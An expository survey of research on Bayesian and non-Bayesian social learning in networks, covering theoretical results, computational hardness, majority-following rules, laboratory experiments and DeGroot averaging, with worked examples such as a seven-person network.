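Arieli and Mueller-Frank (2017), in *Inferring beliefs from actions*, show that for almost every continuous payoff function (in a technical sense), the best action reveals the decision maker's beliefs if and only if the set of actions has no isolated points. An isolated point is an action with a gap around it, so every action in a finite set is isolated. The result has exceptions. If the loss were |a − S| instead of its square, the expected loss would be a straight line in a, and everybody would choose 0 or 1 even though all the numbers in between were available, so their actions would not fully reveal their beliefs.

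According to Mossel and colleagues' 2015 paper, an earlier version of this work proved that forward-looking agents learn on any network if their actions reveal their beliefs. The royal family example shows the difference this makes. If six royals all start out wrong, their signals together typically amount to about 8.6 on the log-likelihood scale. The signal of an average member of the public contributes about 0.97 in favour of the truth, so about nine such signals are enough to cancel the royals' mistake. If everyone's choice shows her exact belief, Mona can subtract what she already knows from what her two neighbours choose and learn two new signals in every period. By period 4 she knows nine, including her own.

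With two actions, Mona's neighbours would all have copied the royals, and they would have made the same choices whether they were 98% or 99.9% sure. Any finite number of options has the same problem. If people could choose among ten levels of confidence, a slightly larger royal family could still lead everybody to choose the highest level whatever their own signals, and from then on nobody would learn anything.

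As the example of the two coin tosses showed, people who reveal their exact beliefs may still fail to pool their information if their signals are not independent given the state. Watching more people can also prevent pooling. In an example from Mueller-Frank's *A general framework for rational learning in social networks*, a group reaches the pooled answer on an incomplete network but not when everyone watches everyone.

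When people choose only once, in sequence, even exact beliefs can be hard to learn from. Dasaratha and He (2019), in *Aggregative Efficiency of Bayesian Learning in Networks*, call this problem confounding. Suppose 100 people each see Dora's choice, combine it with their own normally distributed signal and report the exact belief that results. Victor sees the 100 reports but not Dora's choice, so he cannot separate her signal, which is in every report, from theirs. With K people, the reports are as informative as 4K/(K + 1) independent signals. For K = 100 that is about 3.96 signals, although the reports draw on 101. When people come in generations and each person sees the whole previous generation, Dasaratha and He find that in the long run society gains the equivalent of at most two independent signals per generation, however large the generations are.

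In the repeated model, Victor would not have this problem. He would have seen the 100 people's first choices, which they made before they knew anything about Dora.

### Unknown networks and irregular timing

Ann can interpret Ben's choices only because she knows whom he watches. Mossel and colleagues call this a strong assumption, especially for large networks. They believe their results should also hold when people know only how likely each possible network is, and when people do not all choose at the same time. They did not try to prove either extension because their argument was already long and complicated.

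Some steps clearly carry over. For example, Ann can copy Ben without knowing whom he watches. Mossel and Tamuz also describe a variant in which each person chooses whenever her own clock rings, which happens at random, on average once per period. News could then cross a town almost instantly if the clocks happened to ring in the right order, so Gina and Hugo would no longer be exactly independent, however far apart they lived.

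They would still be almost independent. News from 80 steps away can reach Gina by time 10 only if the 80 clocks along some path ring in the right order by then. The probability of this, summed over all possible paths on the grid, is below 1 in 50,000. The general proof allows for small departures from independence, so this step should still work, but nobody seems to have checked the other steps.

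Results from other models also suggest that people can learn without knowing the network. In the model of Arieli and colleagues, nearly everyone chooses correctly on suitable networks, even though people don't know when they arrived or, apart from their own friends, who came before them. For people who keep receiving signals, *The Social Learning Barrier* extends the planner's scheme to random networks, provided that every network that can occur is strongly connected.

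People must also know each other's strategies. Mueller-Frank considers the case where everyone knows only that the others choose optimally, not which action they take when several are optimal. If everyone observes everyone else, the choices they settle on are still optimal for all of them. On an incomplete network this can fail, as he shows with a three-person example. For myopic agents, the no-ties condition greatly reduces this problem, because an agent then almost never has two equally good actions in any period.

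### Choices that nobody can take back

In *Network and Timing Effects in Social Learning* (Hann-Caruthers, Pan and Tamuz, 2024), people decide when to act but can act only once, as with installing solar panels or having corrective eye surgery. Acting brings a gain if the state is high and an equal loss if it is low, and either amount shrinks by the factor λ for each period of delay. Someone who never acts gets nothing. People therefore have a reason to wait and see what their neighbours do.

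The 2015 theorem guarantees learning on the endless row, but in this model each person's chance of ending up with the right decision there cannot exceed the same limit below 1, however patient people are.

Some people must be willing to adopt in period 0. If everyone planned to wait until period T, whoever adopted then would know no more than at the start, and would have done better to adopt at the start. After period 0, adoption on the row only spreads from neighbour to neighbour. If Ann's neighbour adopts in period 9, Ann can infer that somebody ten places away was confident enough to adopt at once, and that the nine people in between were not, but were each willing to follow.

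Such news is strong evidence, but it rarely arrives. Suppose that it arrives only if all ten people let it through, and that each does so independently with probability 0.7 if the state is high and 0.3 if it is low. Its arrival multiplies the odds of the high state by about 4,800, but even in the high state it arrives less than 3% of the time. The average log-likelihood ratio that Ann gains in the high state from seeing whether the news arrives is 0.34 with one person, 0.61 with three and 0.21 with ten. Hann-Caruthers and colleagues prove that this average has an upper bound that does not depend on the number of people. If each person's contribution alone would leave the probability between ε and 1 − ε, the bound is 2 log ε / log(1 − ε).

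Together, the people in the row have enough information to identify the state. An outsider who saw everybody's decision in period 0 would know it, and a planner could give people rules that would make each of them very likely to be right. But somebody who decides not to adopt ignores that she is also cutting off the people beyond her.

Suppose that everyone watches at least two others, that watching goes one way, and that no two paths ever meet again, so the network is a branching tree. In every symmetric equilibrium, sufficiently patient people are then almost certain to decide correctly. By symmetry, everyone is equally likely to be right, but someone who waits can combine the independent decisions of the people she watches and do better than any one of them. Both can hold only if everyone is nearly always right, which leaves almost nothing to gain by waiting. Hann-Caruthers and colleagues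 also find that people who watch many others are likely to decide correctly if λ is neither too low nor too high, because enough of their neighbours then adopt immediately.

The two models give different results for the row because the parents in the 2015 model choose again every night. If two neighbours keep making different choices, one of them eventually changes her mind. Someone who has bought solar panels cannot change her mind, and her neighbour can refuse to buy them for ever.

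### Messages that change on the way

People in the theorem's model see their neighbours' choices without error. *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2026) studies what happens when information passes through many people and sometimes changes along the way. It cites a study of internet memes which found that people had reposted one meme more than 470,000 times and altered it about 11% of the time.

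In one model, original sources receive independent hints about the state S and pass them on to a learner through chains of T steps. At each step, a message may change from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, each with its own probability below one half. If M is 1 minus the sum of these two probabilities, the share of messages that arrive as 1 is higher by Mᵀ when S = 1 than when S = 0.

Suppose both kinds of error have probability 0.1 and T = 20. Then M is 0.8 and Mᵀ is about 0.012, so 50.6% of messages arrive as 1 if S = 1 and 49.4% if S = 0. A learner who knows the error rates exactly can tell these apart with on the order of 1/M²ᵀ, or about 7,500, sources, though she needs many more to be nearly certain. But the share would also be 50.6% if S = 0 and zeros turned into ones 10.45% of the time instead of 10%. Unless she can rule that out, she cannot learn the state even from infinitely many messages.

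Jackson and colleagues prove that if the learner is even slightly uncertain about the ratio of the two error rates, she learns nothing in the limit as the chains get longer, no matter how many sources there are. People near the sources can still learn, so fully rational people who start with the same beliefs can disagree forever if they are at different distances from the sources.

This result does not contradict the theorem, because the models differ. The people in the chains only pass on what they heard, whereas the agents in the theorem's model all have signals and choose what they think best. Those agents also choose repeatedly, so if Ann misread Ben's choice one night in twenty, she would still soon find out which action he had settled on. Such misreadings would probably do less harm than errors that build up along a chain, but the theorem does not cover them.

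### Studying only the final state

All these variations change how information moves between people. In *Social Learning Equilibria*, Mossel and colleagues describe only the actions people end up choosing. Each agent knows her own signal and some further information, which can be any function of everybody's signals and possibly of chance. A social learning equilibrium is a choice of action for each agent that is optimal given what she knows. In a complete social learning equilibrium, the further information is everybody else's action.

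Suppose an infinite group has private beliefs spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, and everyone chooses the action favoured by most of the signals of eleven particular people. That action is right 75% of the time. Someone outside the eleven whose signal opposes it as strongly as possible still thinks it is right with probability 0.57, so she chooses it too. Any of the eleven whose own signal opposes it also chooses it, because at least six of the other ten signals must favour it. This is therefore a complete social learning equilibrium, even though everyone makes the same wrong choice a quarter of the time.

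With five people instead of eleven, the majority would be right only 68% of the time, and someone with the strongest opposing signal would do better to ignore the majority. So the definition excludes this case. The same reasoning explains the earlier guarantee that a nearly unanimous choice is right at least 70% of the time with these signals. Almost everyone's signal is nearly independent of the shared action, and some of these people have signals close to the strongest possible. They choose the shared action only if it is at least as reliable as their own signals.

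The result holds if each person's signal is nearly independent of all but a limited number of other people's signals. For example, parents who share a midwife can get the same advice, as long as each midwife sees a limited number of families and the midwives do not influence each other.

In a complete social learning equilibrium of an infinite group with independent signals, everyone chooses the same action. The argument uses an outsider who sees all the actions but no signals. If Ann chose 1, she gives S = 1 a probability of at least one half, whatever her signal was. The outsider's probability is the average of the values Ann's could take, so it is also at least one half. If Ben chose 0, by the same reasoning it is at most one half. Disagreement is therefore possible only if everyone is exactly undecided. Mossel and colleagues show that the pooled signals would then have to be evenly balanced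 too, which never happens with infinitely many informative signals.

When people see only some of the others, all but finitely many also choose the same action if people can be ranked so that each sees the final action of everyone ranked no higher than herself. This is possible in an ordinary queue, and in a queue where people arrive in groups, talk to those next to them or can change their minds for five periods.

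Social learning equilibrium covers both one-time and repeated choice because each agent in the underlying game has her own list of periods in which she acts. The tenth person in a queue acts only in period 10, while everybody in the repeated model acts in every period. Any Nash equilibrium of such a game yields a social learning equilibrium, made up of everything the agents have seen and one action for each agent. That action is her last one if she acts a finite number of times, and otherwise any action she takes infinitely often. Mossel and colleagues say that this is essentially a result of Rosenberg and colleagues. Irreversible adoption does not fit, because an adopter may be stuck with a decision she no longer thinks is right.

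What people see can also depend on chance, so the concept allows for random networks and irregular timing. The earlier result about nearly unanimous choices with arbitrarily strong signals also holds in these cases, which proves part of what Mossel and colleagues expected in 2015.

For weaker signals, the proof has to follow choices period by period to rule out, on egalitarian networks, the equilibrium in which everybody follows eleven people. The definition of the final state cannot exclude this equilibrium because it does not include how the group got there.

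## Do real people learn this way?

The theorem assumes that Ann is a remarkable reasoner who knows the whole network and how everyone in it chooses, and who draws every possible conclusion from what her neighbours do. Mossel and colleagues offer the theorem as a benchmark, not a prediction. Mossel and Tamuz think that we can learn very little about real life directly from models of this kind, which can serve at most as allegories.

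### How much there is to work out

The most direct way for Ann to reason is to list every combination of signals that people might have received. Each night she crosses out the combinations in which her neighbours would not have made the choices she saw. She then compares how likely the remaining combinations are if S = 1 and if S = 0. But to know what Ben would have chosen in a given combination, she has to work out what his list would look like, and he has to do the same for the people he watches.

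In period t, only the signals of people within t links of Ann matter. Suppose each person gets one yes-or-no signal. By period 10, 21 people on the endless row are close enough, which gives about two million combinations of signals to consider. On the street grid, 221 people are close enough, which gives about 3 × 10⁶⁶ combinations. If a new signal arrives every period, even the row has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations by period 10. Hazła, Jadbabaie and colleagues describe the procedure for going through these combinations in *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* (2017). With yes-or-no signals, its running time grows roughly like n²4ⁿ for n people, so each additional person multiplies the work by at least four.

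### A shortcut for networks without loops

*Efficient Bayesian Social Learning on Trees* (Kanoria and Tamuz, 2011) gives a much faster method for myopic agents on networks where neighbours watch each other and there are no loops, such as the row. Huang and colleagues used it to calculate the first ten periods.

Suppose Ann stands between Ben and Carl. Even given the state, Ben's and Carl's choices are not independent, because both react to hers. Kanoria and Tamuz therefore imagine replacing Ann with a "zombie" who plays a fixed list of actions whatever happens, while everybody else still takes her for the real Ann. Given the state, nothing now connects Ben's side of the row with Carl's, so the probabilities of what they do can be multiplied. If the list happens to be exactly what the real Ann would have chosen, the imagined network and the real one behave identically. Ann can therefore use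 her own past choices as the list, which gives

P(S | what Ann knows) ∝ P(S) × P(Ann's signal | S) × Q(Ben's choices | Ann's choices, S) × Q(Carl's choices | Ann's choices, S),

where Q is a probability in the network with the zombie and ∝ means "is proportional to". To find Ben's factor, she treats Ben as the zombie for the person on his other side, and so on outwards, going back one period at each step.

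This saves work because Ann has to consider only the sequences of choices a neighbour might make, not every combination of signals behind him. If everyone has d contacts, the number of steps up to period t is exponential in t × d, compared with (d − 1)ᵗ for the full list. With four contacts and ten periods, t × d is 40 and (d − 1)ᵗ is 59,049.

Kanoria and Tamuz also extend the method to networks where many people watch a few hubs, and to networks where people are sometimes absent. In one version, people know only their own neighbourhood and the random process that produced the rest of the network.

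Their paper also addresses how long learning takes when each person gets only one signal, which the 2015 theorem leaves open. They conjecture that on infinite networks without loops, where everyone has the same number of contacts and at least five, the number of periods needed to reduce the probability of error to ε grows only like log log(1/ε). Going from one error in a million to one in a trillion would then take about as many extra periods as going from one in a trillion to one in 10²⁴. They proved this rate for people who follow the majority of their neighbours, and numerical evidence suggests that Bayesian agents learn at least as fast.

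### Why no shortcut works everywhere

Loops in the network make the general problem hard. Hazła and colleagues proved that it is hard by turning a well-known puzzle about maps into a problem for one member of a network.

In one example, a resident lives at each junction on a street map and has a hint for either 0 or 1. Each street has an observer with no hint, who watches the residents at its two ends. The hints are such that an observer chooses 1 in period 1 if at least one of her two residents started with 1. Vera watches all the observers and sees that each has chosen 1. She can conclude that at least one end of every street has a resident with a hint for 1, but she needs to know how many residents probably had such a hint.

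That depends on the smallest set of junctions that touches every street. If even the smallest set contains nearly all the junctions, nearly all the residents must have had a hint for 1. If a clearly smaller set is enough, the way the hints are distributed makes it almost certain that the residents with a hint for 1 also formed a smaller set. Vera also watches one more person, whose evidence for 0 is weaker than the residents' evidence for 1 in the first case and stronger in the second, so she should be almost certain of 1 in the first case and almost certain of 0 in the second.

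It is NP-hard to distinguish maps where 85% of the junctions are enough from maps where 99.9% are needed. A quick method for all such maps would also give quick methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one, and nearly all computer scientists believe that none exists. A quick method for Vera's problem would also give one for the maps. She faces this difficulty as early as period 2, when second-hand information first reaches her. Even telling whether she should be almost sure of 1 or almost sure of 0 is this hard. Hazła and colleagues prove a matching result for people who reveal their exact beliefs.

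A second paper by Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2018), *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard*, showed that the problem with two actions is harder still. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, including all the problems in NP. One of the hardest is to decide whether a statement of the form "for every choice of x there is a choice of y such that for every z …" is true. In the paper's construction, each further alternation between "for every" and "there is" takes another two periods of observation. The proof also works when signals are continuous, when agents watch each other and when agents never come close to a tie.

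These are worst-case results about myopic agents. They rely on specially built networks and exponentially rare patterns of signals, and nobody has shown that Bayesian reasoning is hard on typical networks. The construction also requires Vera to watch as many people as there are streets. On an egalitarian network, at most 1 + d + … + dᵗ people can influence her by period t, so the amount of calculation by any fixed period is bounded regardless of the network's size, although the bound grows extremely fast with t. The calculation is also easy when everyone watches everyone, because Ann then sees every choice Ben saw and can narrow down his signal as Eva did with Finn's.

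Myopic agents could also take many periods to agree. The best general upper bound that Hązła and colleagues cite for yes-or-no signals is n × 2ⁿ periods for n people, or about 21 million for 20 people. Nobody knows whether this bound can be improved.

### What happens if people follow the majority

A much simpler rule is to do whatever most people in one's own neighbourhood did last time, counting oneself and sticking with one's own choice in a tie. In this seven-person network, a line means that two people watch each other, and the number is each person's hint:

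```
Uma (0) -------- Wes (0)          Zoe (1)
   |   \        /   |            /
   |     \    /     |          /
   |       \/       |        /
   |       /\       |      /
   |     /    \     |    /
   |   /        \   |  /
Xia (0) -------- Yusuf (1) ------ Zac (1)
                       \
                         \
                          Zia (1)
```

Suppose S = 1, all hints are equally reliable and everyone follows their own hint in period 0. Yusuf sees everybody's first choice and counts four 1s and three 0s, so he chooses 1 in period 1. If everyone is Bayesian, Uma knows that Yusuf's period 1 choice reflects all seven hints. She, Wes and Xia switch to 1 in period 2, and everybody is right from then on.

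If everyone follows the majority instead, Uma compares three 0s (her own, Wes's and Xia's) with Yusuf's single 1 and stays with 0. Wes and Xia do the same. Nothing changes in any later period, so Uma and Yusuf choose differently for ever, even though they see each other's choices. The agreement theorem rules this out for Bayesian agents, except when they are exactly undecided. Adding a million more people like Zoe around Yusuf would not change what Uma, Wes and Xia choose.

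Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri, in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (2020), call a group a clan if each member has at least as many links to other members as to outsiders. If all the members follow the majority, then once they agree they never change their minds, whatever outsiders do.

Clans occur even on networks where Bayesian agents are certain to learn. On the street grid, the four families around a block each have two contacts on the block and two elsewhere. If all four start out wrong, each sees three wrong choices, including its own, and at most two right ones, so families that follow the majority never switch. With hints that are right 60% of the time, this happens on about 2.6% of blocks. On an endless grid, some families are therefore certain to stay wrong for ever. By contrast, on a loop-free network with five contacts each, every small group has members with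 more links outside the group than inside it, which helps to explain why following the majority can work so well there.

Chandrasekhar and colleagues prove that a mixed population can also fail to learn. Some people get stuck if nobody has more than a fixed number of contacts, a fixed share of people follow the majority, and clans of limited size make up a lasting share of the network as it grows. This happens even if everyone else is Bayesian, forward-looking and aware that they live among majority-followers. In simulations on real networks from 75 Indian villages, with hints right 60% of the time and everyone following the majority, 20–25% of people got stuck on average, and more than 45% in the worst village.

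### Groups of three and groups of seven

Laboratory experiments usually ask people to guess which of two urns the experimenter has picked. Each participant gets one private hint and then guesses repeatedly while seeing her neighbours' earlier guesses. Agranov, Gillen and Persitz review these studies and add one of their own in *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks* (2026).

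The first tests were the three-person experiments of Choi, Gale and Kariv (2012). Each hint was right two times in three, and the three people were connected in a star, a circle or a network where everyone sees everyone. In some versions all three got a hint, and in others each got one with probability two thirds or one third. The myopic Bayesian model fitted the guesses well once it was adjusted to assume that people sometimes choose the worse option, more often when they lose little by it, and expect others to do the same.

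The survey *Networks* (2016) cites an earlier report on such experiments as evidence that people are far from rational even in very small networks. The two readings are closer than they sound. People in the laboratory make mistakes, which the model of Mossel and colleagues rules out. The adjusted model keeps Bayes' rule but no longer assumes that everyone applies it without error.

It is also very hard to test on larger groups, because Ann then has to consider every mistake that anyone might have made as well as every signal. Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimated that a calculation that takes 4.5 hours for three people would take about 377 million years for seven. They instead tested Bayesian agents who don't expect mistakes against majority-followers.

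The experiment involved 665 villagers in the Indian state of Karnataka in 2011 and 350 students of ITAM, a university in Mexico City, in 2017. Groups of seven played on three networks, chosen so that the two rules would lead to different guesses. Each person drew a ball from a bag with five balls of one colour and two of the other, so a hint was right five times in seven. Everyone had a drawing of the whole network and a record of their neighbours' past guesses. After each round, chance decided whether the game continued, and games lasted six rounds on average. In India, a correct guess in a randomly chosen round earned 100 rupees. Together with the fee for taking part, this was just under a day's wage.

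Uma's network illustrates the four comparisons they made. Uma, Wes and Xia should give up their shared mistake. Zoe should copy Yusuf, who sees everything she sees and more. Yusuf knows from period 1 which hint most people had, so he should never change his guess afterwards. He should also ignore Zoe's later guesses, because anything she learns after period 1 comes from him.

| What Bayesian agents would never do | Villagers | Students |
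|---|---|---|
| Stay with a clan's shared mistake when Bayesian agents would have left it | 94.6% | 30.3% |
| Fail to copy a neighbour who sees all that they see and more | 82.9% | 54.5% |
| Change their guess to follow the majority after learning which hint was more common | 94.5% | 60.0% |
| Respond to later guesses of a neighbour who can have nothing new to tell | 93.1% | 61.4% |

Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimate from the whole course of play that 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students were Bayesian. The standard errors are 13 and 18 percentage points, so the villagers' share could well be zero. The two groups differed in many ways besides education, and we can't tell from the experiment which difference mattered.

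The second comparison is a weak test, because Zoe has good reason not to copy Yusuf if she suspects that he isn't Bayesian. The last two comparisons allow for that, but they still assume that first guesses reveal people's hints. Yet about 13% of second-round guesses went against a clear majority of what the person had seen, which both rules forbid. If people make mistakes this often, a later guess may correct an earlier one, so it may be reasonable to respond to it.

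Grimm and Mengel (2020) also used groups of seven, with hints that were right only four times in seven. According to Agranov and colleagues, the experiment used three networks (a star, a circle and a kite) and two ways of distributing four right and three wrong hints. Depending on the treatment, participants knew only their own neighbours, also knew how many links people had, or knew the whole network. Their guesses depended on how much they knew, which is evidence against the majority rule, since someone following it needs to know only her neighbours. When participants knew the whole network, the majority rule predicted individual guesses better than the Bayesian model did, and the two did about equally well for groups.

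Grimm and Mengel propose a rule between the two, in which people give more weight to their own hint the more their neighbours are linked to each other. This makes sense because the guesses of neighbours who watch each other partly repeat the same information. The rule predicted guesses better than either alternative on two further networks.

The complexity of the situation also seems to matter. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (Dasaratha and He, 2017) cites an experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker in which people chose once each, in sequence. Some chose naively, treating each earlier choice as if it reflected only the signal of the person who made it. When everyone saw all earlier choices, Bayesian choices outnumbered naive ones by 14 to 1. When people moved in sets of four and saw only the choices of earlier sets, naive choices outnumbered Bayesian ones by 3 to 2.

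Naive reasoning of this kind can give early signals far too much weight. Dasaratha and He show that a naive person's log-likelihood ratio is the sum of her own signal's ratio and the ratios of everyone she observes. If everyone sees everyone before them and choices reveal exact beliefs, the tenth person counts the first person's signal 256 times and her own only once, so the first signal has half of the total weight. In their model, more links make a wrong consensus more likely, because they cause more double counting. *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019) varied the number of links in the laboratory and found further evidence that people don't properly allow for such repetition.

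### Larger groups

Agranov and colleagues ran 410 games with 833 participants on seven kinds of 18-person networks. Private hints were right 70% of the time, and a game normally ended when nobody had changed their guess for three rounds. More than 92% of first guesses followed the private hint, as every model predicts.

After that, people departed from both models. In the second round, those whose hint disagreed with most of their neighbours' first guesses often stuck with it, although a Bayesian agent and a majority-follower would both have switched. They did this less often when the evidence against their hint was stronger. In the third round, people copied better-informed neighbours far too rarely, and Agranov and colleagues show that following the majority does not explain this either.

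Bayesian agents pool their hints perfectly on a star, where one person sees everybody. But in the laboratory, groups on the star and on two other networks with a central observer did no better when more of the hints were right. The central observers clung to their own hints, and the others didn't trust the observers enough. Both habits do most damage in networks like these.

To test this explanation, Agranov and colleagues gave the central person on one of these networks no hint, and told everyone. This removed more than 70% of the errors that central people had made when their own hint was in the minority, and others copied the central person more often. In Uma's network, Yusuf would have no hint of his own to defend, and the others would know it.

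The two simple models also failed when Agranov and colleagues allowed for mistakes, gave people's own guesses extra weight or mixed Bayesian agents with majority-followers. The mixture that Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimated may therefore fit their seven-person groups but not larger ones.

*Learning in Networks*, the 40-person experiment with a royal family network, also tested a network of loosely connected blocks. Different opinions were more likely to persist in that network, which fits rules where people average or follow their neighbours. Agranov and colleagues counted how its groups did: none ended with everyone right, and 26% ended with fewer right answers than they started with.

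All of this work compares people with myopic agents. Chandrasekhar and colleagues left out the possibility that people choose against their opinion to learn more, because participants' accounts did not suggest it. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the threats and experimentation that make the theory of patient agents so difficult.

### Averaging exact opinions

Uma gets stuck partly because she sees only a 0 or a 1. In DeGroot's model, people state exact numbers and repeatedly average them with their neighbours' numbers, so they all end up with the same weighted average of their initial opinions. Chandrasekhar and colleagues prove that if nobody has more than a fixed number of contacts, large groups that learn this way get the right answer. If people round their opinions to any fixed number of levels, they can still get stuck.

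A person's influence is her weight in the final average. Mossel and Tamuz explain it with a random walk that starts at any person. At each step, the walk moves from the current person to a random member of the group she averages over, which includes herself. A person's influence is the share of time the walk spends at her in the long run. Google's PageRank is the same kind of quantity for web pages.

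Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson used influence to find out when such crowds are wise, in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2010). Suppose the unknown is a number, such as the best room temperature for a baby, and each first opinion is the truth plus an independent error with mean zero and variance σ². If wᵢ is person i's influence, the final opinion has variance σ² Σ wᵢ². The influences add up to 1, so

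(largest w)² ≤ Σ wᵢ² ≤ largest w.

The group's error therefore shrinks to zero as the network grows if and only if the most influential person's share of the influence does too. If one person keeps a third of the influence, as the person at the centre of a star does, the standard deviation of the group's error is at least a third of a single person's, however many people join. If nobody has more than a thousandth of the influence, it is at most about 3% of a single person's.

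For yes-or-no questions, a group can settle on the right answer even if one person's influence doesn't vanish as the group grows. Suppose first guesses are right 60% of the time and everyone rounds the final average. If everyone else in a large crowd has very little influence, one influential person can mislead the crowd only if she has at least a sixth of the total influence.

This condition resembles the egalitarian one and gives the same result in some cases. If watching is mutual, everyone takes plain averages and nobody has more than d contacts, then nobody's influence exceeds (d + 1)/(2n), which shrinks to zero as n grows. Among royals and commoners who take plain averages, a royal family of six keeps more than 96% of the influence, however many commoners there are.

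But neither condition implies the other. If everyone watches everyone, or if people form a one-way ring, each person's influence is 1/n, so averaging works well. However, no fixed d and L cover such networks as they grow.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose people stand in a row, and each watches the two people before her and the one after her. Nobody watches more than three others or has more than three watchers, and every way back takes at most two links. The row is (3, 2)-egalitarian at any length, so the theorem guarantees that Bayesian agents learn as it grows. But the random walk drifts towards the front. Away from the ends, influence satisfies

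wₖ = ¼ (wₖ₋₁ + wₖ + wₖ₊₁ + wₖ₊₂),

which makes it shrink by a factor of √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41 from one person to the next. In a long row the first three people have about 33%, 35% and 19% of the influence. Any two of them together outweigh everybody else, so the group is right exactly when at least two of these three start out right. With first guesses that are right 60% of the time, this has a probability of 65%, whether the row has twenty people or a million.

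Nobody in this row is prominent in the way a royal is, but the people at the front have a lot of influence because their opinions reach the others repeatedly by different routes, and someone who averages treats each repetition as new information. Bayesian agents know the network and can allow for the repetition.

*Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules* (Oukaci, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026) models people who each combine their neighbours' current beliefs by their own rule, which may change over time, and then update the result with a new private signal by Bayes' rule. On a fixed, strongly connected network, and under conditions on the rules and signals, everyone's belief still converges to the truth with probability one. No rule for combining beliefs can make the group learn faster than a limit that depends only on how informative the members'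 signals are.

The way people average does affect how fast they learn. Suppose two people give S = 1 probabilities of 50% and 1%. The ordinary average is 25.5%. After rescaling so that the probabilities of the two states add up to 1, the geometric mean is about 9% and the harmonic mean about 3%. The harmonic mean therefore moves furthest towards whoever has come closest to ruling a state out. Of the family of averages that Oukaci and colleagues compare, it has the highest guaranteed learning speed. They also show that a single member without informative signals can slow the whole network so much that its errors no longer shrink exponentially.
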